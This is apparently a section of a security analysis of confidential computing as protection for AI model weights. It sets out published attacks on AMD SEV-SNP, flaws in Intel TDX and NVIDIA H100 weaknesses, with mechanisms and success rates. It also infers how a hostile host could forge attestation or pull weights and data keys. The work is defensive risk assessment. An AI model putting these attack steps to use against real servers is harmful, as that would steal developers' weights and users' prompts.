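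Schlüter and colleagues' experience shows why these figures are hard to interpret. They set out to study whether untrusted start-up firmware could misconfigure the connections inside a processor, a danger both AMD and Intel have to guard against. They write that analysis of Intel's chips "quickly turns out to be infeasible" because the mechanism that checks the configuration is proprietary and undocumented. They moved to AMD because it offered documentation, open reference code and binaries they could analyse.

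That material helped them at nearly every stage. They learned from a comment in openSIL, AMD's open-source start-up code, that the PSP locks the routing registers by setting a particular bit. They used the source code of coreboot, an open-source replacement for motherboard firmware, to understand some of the commands that pass between the main cores and the PSP. They found where the debug setting is stored by reading AMD's published SEV firmware. They also needed a motherboard that accepts modified firmware, and found one for AMD's newest generation. Their work produced an attack on AMD and no findings about Intel.

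The number of published flaws in a product is roughly the number that exist multiplied by the share that somebody finds and reports. If AMD and Intel each had 20 flaws, and outsiders found and reported half of AMD's and one in twenty of Intel's, the published counts would be ten and one. With these invented numbers, two equally flawed products produce exactly Intel's ratio. Intel could also have fewer flaws, and it is impossible to tell from the counts alone which explanation is right. AMD published its SEV source code in August 2023, during the period that Intel's count covered.

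The same bias exists within Intel's own products. Microsoft's and Google's reviews of TDX 1.5 mostly found flaws in the module, whose source the reviewers could read. Neither team read MCHECK's code, so neither could have found a flaw in it by reading it. The 2023 review did consider a malicious BIOS and, as Schlüter and colleagues report, identified no weakness there, but its reviewers complained that they lacked the specification and source code. A clean record is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have found and published any flaw. For MCHECK and for NVIDIA's GPU firmware, the chance of that seems fairly low.

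The flaws that researchers have found in AMD's chips are still real, and a thief can use one on an unpatched machine regardless of why researchers looked there. But because of the selection effect, a shorter list of known vulnerabilities is not a good reason for a developer to move its weights from AMD to Intel, or to feel safer about the GPU than the CPU.

Vendors also have a perverse incentive to keep their firmware closed. A vendor that publishes its code and invites reviewers will accumulate a longer public record of vulnerabilities than a competitor that does neither, and the competitor can advertise the difference.

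### Three thought experiments

Possible remedies include opening the source, reproducible builds, and transparency logs. Reproducible builds tie the source to the signed file. A transparency log is a public record of every release, and the vendor can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from its devices. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple logs every production build, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose attested measurements match the log.

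Caliptra is the main example of an open root of trust whose circuit design and firmware are both public. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it, and chipmakers can build it into their own processors. It holds a chip's identity and measures the firmware that loads after it. It does not take over the PSP's other work, such as filling in the RMP, so a chip that contains Caliptra could still run closed firmware for isolation.

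These measures help with different problems, as three invented cases show:

| Measure | Closed firmware without flaws | Open firmware on a faulty interconnect | Vendor forced to sign malicious firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source access | Gives the developer grounds for trust | Shows what the code requests, not what the chip does | Little, as the malicious code is not in the published source |
| Reproducible builds | Connect those grounds to the signed file | Nothing | Expose the mismatch if somebody obtains the file |
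| Transparency log | Shows that everyone receives the same file | Nothing | Makes the vendor publish the file or have key services refuse it |
| Open root of trust | Makes one component inspectable | Nothing beyond its own circuits | Can report the file's true hash if the chip and its certificates are genuine |

If the PSP's firmware were perfect but AMD published none of it, the weights would be as safe as they would be with open code. Premise 2 would be true and the thief would still fail, so secrecy alone cannot establish that confidential computing is broken. But the developer could not check the code and would have to judge its safety from the vendor's record, private reviews and the vendor's interest in its own reputation. That evidence may be enough for an ordinary trade secret, but it is thin when the weights must be protected against a state, which might have obtained the source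 code and know more about the firmware than the developer does.

**Open firmware on a faulty interconnect.** Even if AMD published everything the PSP runs, with reproducible builds, and the code were correct, the PSP could ask to write a protective entry to main memory and the chip's internal network could deliver the request somewhere else. This is close to what Schlüter and colleagues found. The published header file describes a setting that requests ordinary memory, yet the hardware checked its rules for attached devices first. They could not determine whether this was a hardware bug, intended behaviour with a misleading comment, or a lost signal. Finding out which it was, and whether a fix needs a new generation of chips, requires access to the hardware design or the firmware.

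The real case also involved a mistake in the firmware, which never confirmed that the routing registers were locked. A careful reader of the source might have caught that. But the PSP did check that its critical tables were in ordinary memory, and that check would look sound to anyone who assumed the routing couldn't change. Source code reflects its programmers' assumptions about the hardware, and somebody has to test those assumptions on a real machine. Swidowski and colleagues had a TDX server for live testing, which Google's 2023 review did not, and they used it both to confirm flaws and to rule them out. One apparent leak in the source code proved harmless when they tried to exploit it, because the processor stops speculative execution at that point.

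Suppose a government orders a chipmaker to sign a version of its firmware that copies memory keys, and to give it to one cloud provider. None of the published source contains the malicious code, and the malicious build has a valid signature because the vendor signed it. AMD's report-signing key depends on the chip's secrets and the firmware's version number, so a malicious build that kept an approved version number would appear to get the same key as the legitimate build, and its reports would look identical.

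Reproducible builds would expose the file only if somebody outside the operation obtained it. A transparency log solves this if the developer's key service refuses any firmware whose hash is missing from the log, because the vendor would then have to publish the malicious file for anyone to examine. The vendor could still comply with the order, but doing so in secret would be much harder. This check also depends on a trustworthy hash, and firmware that signs its own reports can report a false one. An independent root of trust such as Caliptra could measure the file before it runs.

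Even this arrangement has a gap, because the chipmaker also certifies which keys belong to genuine chips. A government that can compel the chipmaker to sign firmware can presumably also compel it to certify a key that exists only in software. An attacker holding that key could then forge any report without installing anything. Closing the gap would require a public log of certificates too, and some way to confirm that each certificate corresponds to a physical chip. An open circuit design would not solve this either, since a customer cannot easily confirm that the silicon matches the design.

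Guarding against a compelled update conflicts with patching quickly. A developer who accepts every new version at once closes known flaws quickly, but would accept a malicious update just as quickly. Waiting for outsiders to inspect each release lowers that risk but leaves known flaws open longer. For most developers, known flaws are probably the larger danger, because reviewers keep finding real ones, while the compelled update is hypothetical.

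### Whether AI makes closed firmware easier to audit

The most detailed evidence from 2026 comes from Swidowski and colleagues, who used Google's Gemini models in their review of TDX. They looked for Spectre gadgets, pieces of code where the processor runs ahead of a safety check and leaves traces of data it should not have read. They gave Gemini the source code and the relevant part of the specification for each of 97 functions. The run took about five hours and produced about 200 reports.

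Almost half of the reports were duplicates. Others described memory that the attacker could already read, or bounds that the code enforced in a way Gemini had missed. After three days of sorting, the reviewers had 16 plausible gadgets. Intel had already fixed nine of them, two were not exploitable on existing processors, and five were new. The new ones led to three CVEs, among the five vulnerabilities the review published. That is a substantial result for a few days' work on code that several expert teams had already examined.

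Gemini was less productive at finding memory corruption and logic errors. Its reports looked convincing even when they were wrong, so checking them took most of the effort. It sometimes missed a bounds check just before the access it flagged. The reviewers found that a fresh session was better at catching such mistakes than the session that had made them. The debug flaw in live migration, the most serious finding, came from the wider review, which the reviewers describe as a thorough reading of the module's functions with help from static analysis and language models.

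All of this work used source code, so it shows that AI makes open firmware easier to audit, but it shows little about closed binaries. Compiled code lacks most of the names, comments and file structure that the reviewers say made Gemini's task manageable. Many of Gemini's errors came from missing information about the hardware, and a binary contains even less of that. But the reviewers did this work in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not take in the whole module and its specification at once. Newer models may handle machine code far better, so the limits they reported may not last. Schlüter and colleagues automated part of their search through closed motherboard firmware by matching known patterns of instructions, and do not report using a language model.

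Encryption is a stronger barrier to auditing than withholding source code. No AI model can analyse MCHECK until somebody obtains a readable copy, so better AI tools make unencrypted closed firmware easier to audit without doing the same for encrypted firmware.

The benefits will also be uneven. Chipmakers can gain the most if they choose to look, because they have the source code, hardware design and test machines for everything they ship. Google had much of this for the TDX module, and Intel's engineers answered its questions. An independent researcher can run the same kind of search on the module's public source, but has only binaries for the GPU. A thief has the same access, but needs only one working flaw and has no reason to report it. A state that has stolen a vendor's source code would be better placed to find flaws than any of the vendor's customers.

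## How attackers have misled AMD's security processor

Premise 3 is that this kind of firmware has exploitable flaws, and AMD's PSP offers the most evidence for testing it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, overlapping teams of researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks in which a hostile host defeats SEV-SNP by interfering with the PSP's work: RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior.

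All five attacks worked reliably on chips that AMD sells. In most of them, the PSP's code did roughly what AMD intended, but the attacker changed the hardware settings around it. Someone who read the firmware's source might therefore have missed much of the problem.

### Why SEV-SNP is vulnerable at start-up

The RMP can protect its own pages only once its entries are correct, so AMD needs another way to keep the hypervisor out while the PSP fills in the table. *RMPocalypse* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem".

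An attacker who gets past the temporary protection does not have to break any encryption. Schlüter and colleagues found that only the RMP stops the hypervisor from overwriting a CVM's guest context page, which holds its debug setting and launch measurement. The PSP does not check the page's encrypted contents for tampering, so a host that can edit the RMP can also change the page.

All five attacks falsify the debug setting, the measurement, or both. A false debug setting makes the PSP decrypt the CVM's memory for the host, and a false measurement lets the wrong program pass attestation.

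### RMPocalypse: a gap between two protections

RMPocalypse requires control of the hypervisor. While the PSP writes the RMP, a barrier in the memory controller blocks the main cores from that part of memory. But the barrier doesn't affect what a core puts in its own caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recent data and write it back to main memory later. A hostile hypervisor can therefore prepare altered data for the RMP's addresses and leave it in a cache until the PSP finishes.

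Once the barrier is removed, the cores check the RMP instead, but only when a program writes to the cache. The altered data is already there, so they don't check it. Neither protection applies when the cache writes that data back to main memory, where it overwrites what the PSP wrote.

One such eight-byte write is enough, because it can change the entry that protects the RMP itself. The attacker can then alter every other entry. The researchers report that the attack succeeds every time and affects Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the generations that support SEV-SNP. They used it to forge attestation, turn on debugging, read and write encrypted memory, and restore an old copy of a CVM's registers.

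The PSP wrote the right values in this attack. *RMPocalypse* attributes the failure to a mismatch between two protections, each designed as if the other covered the caches. AMD's start-up sequence could presumably have prevented the failure by emptying the caches before lifting the barrier, so the sequence's design is partly to blame.

### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller pieces of silicon, and a network called Infinity Fabric carries requests between them. The fabric sends each request either to main memory or to an attached device, such as a network card, after looking up the requested address in two sets of routing rules. On Zen 5, one set has 20 ranges for main memory and the other has 16 for devices.

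The PSP sets the memory routes, and nobody can change them afterwards. The untrusted UEFI sets the device routes, because the motherboard's maker knows where each device is. This is safe only if the PSP checks the result. The UEFI is also supposed to request that the PSP lock the device routes before the operating system starts.

Fabricked requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI, but no physical access to the machine. Schlüter and colleagues modified the UEFI so that it never requested the lock. The machine still started with SEV-SNP available, because the PSP's firmware did not check that the lock was on.

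Unlocked device routes seemed harmless at first, since SEV-SNP does not use device addresses for anything important. The researchers tried several ways to exploit them and failed. They could not change the memory routes at any stage, and sending device traffic to main memory crashed the machine. They also wrote a test value to main memory from a main core and set a device route to cover the same address, but the core still read back the correct value. A main core's request to the fabric specifies the kind of destination, so the overlapping device route had no effect.

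Requests from attached devices don't include that information. When the researchers had a network card access memory, the fabric checked the device routes first and used the memory routes only if none matched. They found that the PSP connects to the fabric on the same side as the devices. Its requests for main memory also went through the device routes, although AMD's published code suggests they should not.

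In the researchers' attack, just before the hypervisor requests SEV-SNP, it adds a device route covering the memory that holds the RMP and points the route to a place where no device responds. When the PSP writes its protective entries, the fabric silently discards them, but initialisation still reports success. The RMP therefore still contains whatever the hypervisor left in it, including permission for the hypervisor to edit the table. The hypervisor then restores the normal routes, and the machine appears to be a properly protected server.

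#### Reading a protected machine

The guest context page is encrypted, so the host cannot set the debug bit directly. But if the host changes the encrypted block that contains the bit, the block decrypts to effectively random data, and the bit has a 50% chance of being on. If the bit is off, the host can try again.

In 1,006 trials, the attack needed 1.97 attempts on average and 21 in the worst case. It took 1.59 milliseconds on average, including failed attempts. The CVM receives no sign of the failures. Once the attack succeeds, the PSP reads or writes any of the CVM's memory at the host's request.

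The host can do this after the CVM has passed attestation with debugging off. Schlüter and colleagues say the CVM cannot detect the change. Requesting a new report every few minutes may not reveal it either, because each request passes through the hypervisor. A host that had saved the original encrypted block could presumably restore it before forwarding the request.

#### Forging the report

Forging attestation is more direct. The host starts an approved program in one CVM and copies its encrypted measurement. It then starts a different program in another CVM, overwrites that CVM's measurement with the copy, and requests a report. The PSP signed a report describing the approved program every time. The PSP encrypts measurements with a new key whenever the machine starts, so the copy works only on the same machine until the next restart, but this hardly restricts a host that runs both CVMs.

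#### How far the result extends

The researchers ran Fabricked on one Zen 5 chip, an EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. They also chose not to try it on a rented cloud machine, because cloud providers restrict changes to firmware and a mistake might have permanently disabled the machine.

Some motherboards have a separate chip that accepts only UEFI firmware signed by the motherboard's maker. This could stop an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor but cannot get malicious firmware signed. It would not stop a dishonest provider that designs its own motherboards, as some do. SEV-SNP also does not check whether the chip is present. Fabricked is therefore easier to carry out for the company that owns the server than for a hacker who breaks into it.

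### BreakFAST and Staleus: control of the hypervisor is enough

*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker who lacks a privilege gets a component that has it to act for them. AMD processors contain internal devices that manage functions such as power, and software controls these devices by writing to particular addresses. The hypervisor can choose where those addresses lie, but the chip refuses some of the hypervisor's writes. Each request has a privilege level from 0 (highest) to 7 (lowest). The hypervisor's requests have level 7, and those from the security processor (PSP) have level 0.

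The attacker moves a device's addresses so that they overlap with the memory of a CVM that the attacker created. The hypervisor then requests a routine PSP operation on that memory. The PSP checks that the target is ordinary memory and carries out the write at level 0, but the write goes to the device.

Using this method, the researchers reached a barely documented component called FASTREG, which gives access to the chip's internal control network. They used that network to switch off the SEV-SNP check that keeps attached devices out of CVM memory. Any device under the host's control could then read and write that memory. The researchers forged attestation and enabled debugging on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips with 100% accuracy, in 1 to 25 milliseconds. They did not need to know what the victim was running.

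When AMD's security processor (PSP) reads or writes main memory, the hardware normally checks whether a main core has a newer copy of the data in its cache. The PSP is an Arm core, so AMD connects it to the fabric through a bridge that translates between two signalling standards. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found in *STALEUS* that the hypervisor can turn off the cache check by changing a setting in this bridge, without changing the routes.

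With the check off, the PSP and the main cores can read different values from the same address. The PSP may read an old value from memory while a cache holds a newer one. When the PSP writes a new value, old data left in a cache can later overwrite it. The researchers used this to forge the guest context page without redirecting any requests.

In tests on an EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5), the Staleus attack succeeded every time. It let the attacker read and write a confidential VM's memory, insert code into the VM, and bias its Linux kernel's random number generator. The project page, *Staleus* (2026), confirms that the attacker needs only hypervisor privileges. An intruder who has taken over the host but cannot replace its UEFI could therefore use both BreakFAST and Staleus.

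### Mior: the same result from a separate flaw

*Mior* (2026) also targets the initialisation of the RMP. It redirects the PSP's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, whereas Fabricked made the writes disappear. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team used a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads the values back to check them. The card had stored the values and could return them, so start-up finished without errors. Part of the real RMP, including the entry that protects the table itself, never received its initial values.

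From there, the hypervisor could rewrite the RMP's protections. In all 1,000 attempts, the team enabled debugging on a CVM that had it disabled, then read and wrote its memory through the PSP. In another test, the team copied a harmless CVM's measurement into a malicious CVM, whose attestation reports then described the harmless program. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory.

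The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI, and a PCIe device such as a graphics card. AI servers already contain several such devices. The team tested one EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, but had no machines of those generations on which it could change the UEFI.

The team also says that Mior is unrelated to Fabricked's flaw and to AMD's fix for it. For a model owner, this is perhaps the most worrying thing about Mior, because AMD had fixed one flaw that let attackers stop the PSP's writes from reaching memory, but another remained.

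*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the same research group, argues that this problem will last. The fabric's settings are spread across dozens of interacting components, and the group believes nobody can exhaustively test or formally verify them all. The group has some interest in promoting a class of attack that it discovered and named, but it has now published four attacks on the fabric with different causes, so more seem likely.

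| Attack | Access needed | Chips | Reported success | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | 100% | Memory access, forged reports, replay of old registers |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and UEFI | Zen 5 | Debugging after 1.97 tries on average; forged reports every time | Memory access, forged reports |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | 100% | Memory access, forged reports |
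| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | 100% | Memory access, code insertion, biased random numbers |
| Mior | Hypervisor, UEFI and a PCIe device | Zen 5 | All 1,000 attempts | Memory access, forged reports |

### Flaws in the main cores

SEV-SNP can also fail when the PSP and everything around it work correctly, because the CVM runs on the processor's main cores. StackWarp and Skyfall exploit those cores' hardware, and CVE-2024-56161 lets an attacker replace part of the low-level code that runs on them.

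#### StackWarp

A running program uses an area of memory called the stack to store local data and the point to return to when a function ends. The stack pointer marks the current position in it. AMD's cores contain a stack engine, a circuit that speeds up changes to this pointer. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, shows that a hostile host can use it to shift the stack pointer inside a CVM.

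The host makes the CVM's own programs use the wrong data or jump to the wrong place, without reading the CVM's memory directly. It does this through a control bit that AMD had not documented, while running code alongside the CVM on the same core. The attack requires hyperthreading, which lets one core run two streams of instructions at once.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the team recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature, got around the password checks of two standard Linux programs, and ran code in the kernel of a CVM. AMD rated the flaw medium severity. That seems low for someone hiding weights, since code running in the kernel can read everything the CVM holds.

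A customer can avoid this attack without waiting for a fix from AMD, unlike the attacks on the PSP. Giersfeld and colleagues list multithreading among the settings that a CVM's owner chooses and the attestation report shows. A developer can therefore refuse to release its key to a CVM that allows multithreading, though turning it off reduces performance somewhat.

#### Skyfall

Skyfall, an attack from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, extracts data that a core has left in its cache. To save time, an AMD core uses a short hash of an address to predict which part of the cache holds the data it needs. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the core may briefly use the wrong data before it finishes checking. Earlier attacks exploited these shared hashes for the addresses that ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the core computes the same kind of hash for physical memory addresses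 and for some of its internal data.

In the attack on SEV-SNP, the hypervisor makes a CVM fail to start. The core loads part of the CVM's saved state into its cache before the failure, then skips the usual clean-up. The hypervisor then reads this data through the hash collisions. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test CVM.

The team modified the CVM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, so the demonstration was easier than a real theft would be. The team says an attacker could instead use SEV-Step, an existing technique for running a CVM one instruction at a time. That is plausible, but the demonstration is weaker evidence than the attacks on unmodified CVMs.

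Skyfall also recovered decrypted microcode updates, which shows that a flaw in the chip can give outsiders a readable copy of encrypted firmware that is otherwise nearly impossible to audit.

#### The microcode-signature flaw

The faulty signature check described earlier (CVE-2024-56161) let a host administrator load malicious microcode. Microcode helps check and update the PSP's table, the RMP, and a malicious version could presumably skip those checks. The attacker would not need to mislead the PSP, because the attacker's own code would enforce that table.

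### Sorting the flaws by cause

The argument against TEEs concerns flaws in firmware, so it matters whether an attack exploits an error in the PSP's code, changes the conditions in which correct code runs, or bypasses the PSP through the main cores. Some attacks do more than one of these.

| Flaw | Cause | Would reading the firmware's source have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Surroundings: caches can hold data past the start-up barrier | Unlikely without knowing when the hardware makes its checks |
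| Fabricked | PSP code: no check of the lock. Surroundings: wrong routing rules apply | The missing check, yes; the routing behaviour, no |
| BreakFAST | PSP code: excessive privilege. Surroundings: devices can overlap memory | The privilege, yes; the overlap, only with other code and testing |
| Staleus | Surroundings: the host can disable the PSP's cache checks | Unlikely |
| Mior | Surroundings: a device impersonates memory | Unlikely |
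| StackWarp | Main core: stack engine | No |
| Skyfall | Main core: cache prediction | No |
| CVE-2024-56161 | Main core: faulty check in read-only code | Probably, but only in the source of that read-only code |

None of the five attacks on the PSP comes from its code alone. The clearest coding error is the missing lock check in Fabricked, which Schlüter and colleagues classify as a firmware vulnerability. Adding the check would not have been enough, because a malicious UEFI could create the overlapping route before requesting the lock. The PSP also has to look for overlaps again after locking.

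BreakFAST depends partly on a questionable choice in the firmware, which uses the PSP's highest privilege even for routine hypervisor requests that do not require it. A careful reader of AMD's published source might have questioned this, because it includes a header file that lists the privilege levels. To find the attack, the reader would also have needed to discover that the hypervisor could place an internal device on top of ordinary memory. The researchers used AMD's open-source start-up code to learn which devices could be moved, and confirmed it by experiment.

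Source code would probably have helped less with the other three. Google's reviewers had the Zen 3 firmware's source in 2022, but RMPocalypse still affected Zen 3 three years later. This is only one case, but the flaw depended on the order in which different parts of the chip check a write, which the firmware's source might not describe.

Staleus drew on source code for another AMD product. AMD's public start-up code mentions the bridge but omits the security-relevant definitions. Schlüter and Shinde found a version of them in the Linux kernel's driver for an AMD graphics chip from 2017, guessed that the processor had similar settings, and searched for them on a real machine. They might never have looked for this setting without that driver, so open source did help them, but reading the PSP's own firmware would not have been enough.

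Reading the PSP's source code would not reveal StackWarp or Skyfall, because the faults are in circuits. To find them, an outsider would need the chip's design, and even then might not foresee how its parts interact. The microcode-signature flaw fits the argument against closed firmware better, since it is an error in AMD's closed code. But that code runs on the main cores, not on a security coprocessor.

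Premise 3 is therefore true of AMD as it stands. Fabricked and BreakFAST rely in part on mistakes in the PSP's firmware, and Google's review found further flaws there. But the premise understates the problem by mentioning only firmware. Most of these attacks would have been possible even if AMD had published all the PSP's code, and a flawless PSP would not have stopped StackWarp or Skyfall. The evidence supports the broader claim that AMD's protection as a whole has exploitable flaws, but gives less support to the claim that secret firmware is the main cause.

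### What a hostile host could do to a model server

The researchers attacked test CVMs, not machines serving a model, so the consequences for weights are an inference from the deployment described earlier. The inference is fairly direct, because a model server's CVM holds everything a thief needs to steal them.

A host that has enabled debugging could copy the weights from the CVM's memory after the loader decrypts them, but for a large model that might mean moving hundreds of gigabytes through the PSP one page at a time. Reading the tiny data key and using it to decrypt the file already in the provider's storage would be much quicker. The loader can erase the key after use, but this gives little protection because the host can turn on debugging as soon as the CVM passes attestation, before the key arrives.

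Access to the CVM's memory also defeats the GPU's protection, because the host can read the master secret and tamper with the program that checks the GPU's report. Even after the weights have reached the GPU, the host could still read users' prompts and the model's answers, and it could copy the weights the next time the server loads the model.

A host that can forge attestation does not need to attack a working deployment, because it can request the data key for its own loader. The report would have a genuine signature from a genuine AMD chip, and the request would look normal in the developer's records. A thief who had only the encrypted file could try the same with their own server, if the key service accepted requests from machines outside the provider's data centre. A dishonest provider could also use a forged report to convince users that it was running an approved program while it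 recorded their prompts.

A host that can influence the random numbers that the loader uses to create its temporary key pair, as Staleus allows, might be able to work out the private key. It could then use that key to read the data key as it crosses the network.

The attacks on the main cores threaten the same secrets. A host that used StackWarp to run code in the CVM's kernel could send out the weights or the data key. Skyfall would be better suited to stealing the data key, which has to pass through the processor's registers when the loader uses it.

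Schlüter and colleagues cite two older attacks on SEV-SNP, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that leaked the weights and user inputs of neural networks through observed changes in the encrypted memory. Ciphertext hiding is meant to stop a host from observing that memory, but Mior shows that a host can bypass the feature by having the PSP decrypt the memory.

Some of the attacks are harder for an intruder than for a provider because of when they work. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior work only while SEV-SNP is starting, before any CVM exists. A hacker who takes over a server that is already running the model would have to interrupt the service, restart SEV-SNP, and wait for the developer's CVM to come back. Somebody might notice the interruption, although servers also restart for ordinary reasons. BreakFAST works while SEV-SNP is running, so an intruder can use it without restarting it. A dishonest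 provider can use any of the five attacks, since it can prepare the machine before the developer's first CVM starts.

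## What is known about Intel and NVIDIA flaws

Intel's and NVIDIA's chips have a much shorter record of public attacks than AMD's. The main evidence on NVIDIA's confidential mode is one detailed study by outsiders and some brief security bulletins. Testing premise 3 on these two companies therefore requires deciding how much evidence a lack of known attacks provides.

### The boot flaw in Intel's Management Engine

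The best-known flaw in the Management Engine (ME), CVE-2019-0090, is in its boot ROM, the permanent code that runs first when the engine starts. SecurityWeek reports that a partner told Intel about it, that Intel published an advisory in May 2019, and that the security company Positive Technologies later found it independently. The flaw affected most chipsets Intel had released in the previous five years. Intel's updates could make it harder to exploit, but nobody can rewrite the ROM in a finished chip.

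Intel designed the engine so that an attacker running code in any of its firmware modules still could not get the Chipset Key, its root cryptographic key. In comments that Security Affairs published, Positive Technologies argued that the ROM flaw defeats this design because the attacker takes control at an earlier stage. Someone with the key could decrypt data that the chipset protects. IT Pro's *Intel ‘unable to fix’ critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw* lists server firmware among the affected products, along with tablets and Intel's remote-management feature. According to Dark Reading's *Physical Flaws*, Positive Technologies built a working attack but withheld it.

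The flaw probably has little bearing on today's TDX servers. The oldest processors in Intel's TDX advisories are fourth-generation Xeons, which came out years after Intel learned of the problem, and at least one chipset family of the time, Ice Point, did not have it. Even on an affected machine, an attacker would need a route from the ME to something TDX trusts, and nobody has published one. The case is more useful as a warning against relying on a clean public record, since this root of trust shipped for years with a serious flaw the public did not know about.

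### Flaws in TDX since 2025

Intel's recent TDX flaws are more relevant because an attacker can exploit them with software alone. In August 2025, Intel disclosed a locking error in the TDX module (Intel, *2025.2 IPU*, 2025) and a random-number generator with a predictable seed (Intel, 2025). In February 2026, it published the five vulnerabilities from Google's second review and one that its own staff had found (Intel, 2026). In August 2026, it disclosed three more in the module (Intel, 2026) and one in the Xeon 6 processor itself (Intel, 2026).

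The table leaves out two flaws that only let an attacker disrupt the service, because a hostile host can switch the machine off anyway. Scores run from 0 to 10. Intel used a newer scoring scale in 2026, so the 2025 score is not directly comparable.

| Disclosed | Cause | Effect | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Improper locking | A privileged user gains further privileges | 4.1, medium | Module 1.5.13 |
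| August 2025 | Predictable random seed | Leaks information | Low | Firmware update |
| February 2026 | Interrupted migration import | The host takes over a CVM | 8.4, high | Module 1.5.24 or 2.0.14 |
| February 2026 | Length calculation falls below zero | The host reads the module's memory | 5.6, medium | Same |
| February 2026 | Three speculative reads | Leak the module's memory | 5.6 each, medium | Same |
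| August 2026 | Improper authentication | Leaks information and raises privileges | 7.0, high | Later than 1.5.28 or 2.0.16 |
| August 2026 | Insecure storage of secrets | Leaks information | 6.8, medium | Same |
| August 2026 | Access control too coarse in Xeon 6 | Leaks information | 4.3, medium | Microcode update |

Swidowski and colleagues point out that a single host can exploit the migration flaw described earlier by acting as both source and destination. The host starts a migration, never finishes it, and keeps reading the CVM's memory while the CVM continues to run. Intel fixed the flaw by adding a module state that blocks the ordinary set-up function once an import has begun. A careless migration policy could still let a CVM move from a server with the fix to one without it.

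The length error is less serious by itself. To exploit it, an attacker creates a CVM and a malicious migration helper, the small virtual machine that handles the keys for a transfer. The helper gives the host the migration key, so the host can write a malformed record and encrypt it correctly. When the TDX module reads that record, it miscalculates a length and returns up to 8 kilobytes of its own working memory. This can reveal the addresses of the module's code and data and a secret value it uses to detect overwritten memory. The leak doesn't include the weights, but it would help an attacker who had also found a way to write to the module's memory.

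Versions 1.5.24 and 2.0.14, which fixed the flaws Google found, are both in the range that Intel listed as vulnerable six months later, in August 2026. Intel's employees found all of the August flaws, and the company published little about how they work. For the Xeon 6 flaw, Intel gives the location only as "some subsystem". An attacker needs only an ordinary user account to exploit it, although the attack is complex.

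Outside researchers have also attacked TDX using side channels, which reveal secrets through timing and other traces of a program's activity. Swidowski and colleagues cite two such attacks, TDXdown and TDXploit, and note that researchers have bypassed TDX's defences against running a CVM one instruction at a time. Their review did not cover attacks that reveal a CVM's pattern of memory accesses.

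Premise 3 is therefore true of Intel's TDX module. But the module's source is public, so its flaws provide little evidence about whether secrecy is the problem. None of the recent flaws is known to be in MCHECK.

### What outsiders found on the H100

Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s and two AMD processors, but its software let them assign only one GPU to a CVM. So they could not test how GPUs protect data they send to each other, which matters because large models often do not fit on one GPU. They also did not test the later Blackwell generation.

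These weaknesses mostly reveal what the GPU is doing rather than the data it is working on. The exposed command fields described earlier, for example, are easy to find. A table in shared memory lists the address of every part of the command queue, and its first entry is the table's own address. A hostile host can find the table by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address. From there it can find the unencrypted command headers and infer a command's type from its length with high accuracy.

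Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that measured the timing could distinguish large transfers from small ones. This would be little help to someone trying to copy a model, because the weights travel by another path.

The other weaknesses involve SEC2, the GPU's security processor. The pointers to its next commands are unprotected, so a host might direct it to commands the host had written, but SEC2 checks command signatures and should reject forged ones. The signal that memory has been wiped is also unprotected, because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. A false signal might make the driver reuse memory before it has been wiped, though the researchers did not show that this leaks anything.

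The researchers recommended encrypting the command headers and pointers as well as the commands, and disguising the timing differences. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team but do not mention a reply. They noticed that newer drivers use separate keys for wiping memory, whereas an earlier version reused a key from other tasks. One of the new keys is not yet in use, and they speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the wipe commands. It is unclear whether their report influenced the switch to separate keys.

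The study is moderately good news for a model owner. Before confidential GPUs existed, researchers had reconstructed neural networks by watching memory traffic and traffic between the CPU and GPU, and the leaks Gu and colleagues found are minor by comparison. But their tests did not cover the path that carries the weights, and they would probably have missed a flaw such as a memory error in the GSP's closed code.

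### NVIDIA's firmware bulletins

NVIDIA has disclosed several flaws in the firmware of its data-centre systems since the start of 2025. None of the published descriptions mentions confidential mode.

In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council relayed a warning about two flaws in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper boards. One lets an attacker who already has administrator access to the server's remote-management chip take over the controller that manages the GPU board. The other lets a customer with access to a GPU write to an unsupported setting in the GPU's start-up firmware (VBIOS). Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025) rates both low, but the UAE advisory scores them 8.1 and 6.8.

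The management-controller flaw has the higher score but may matter little to a model owner. Gu and colleagues write that confidential mode should withstand a hostile management chip and even an attacker who installs a different VBIOS. An attacker who hijacks the controller should therefore gain nothing as long as the GPU's signature checks and attestation work.

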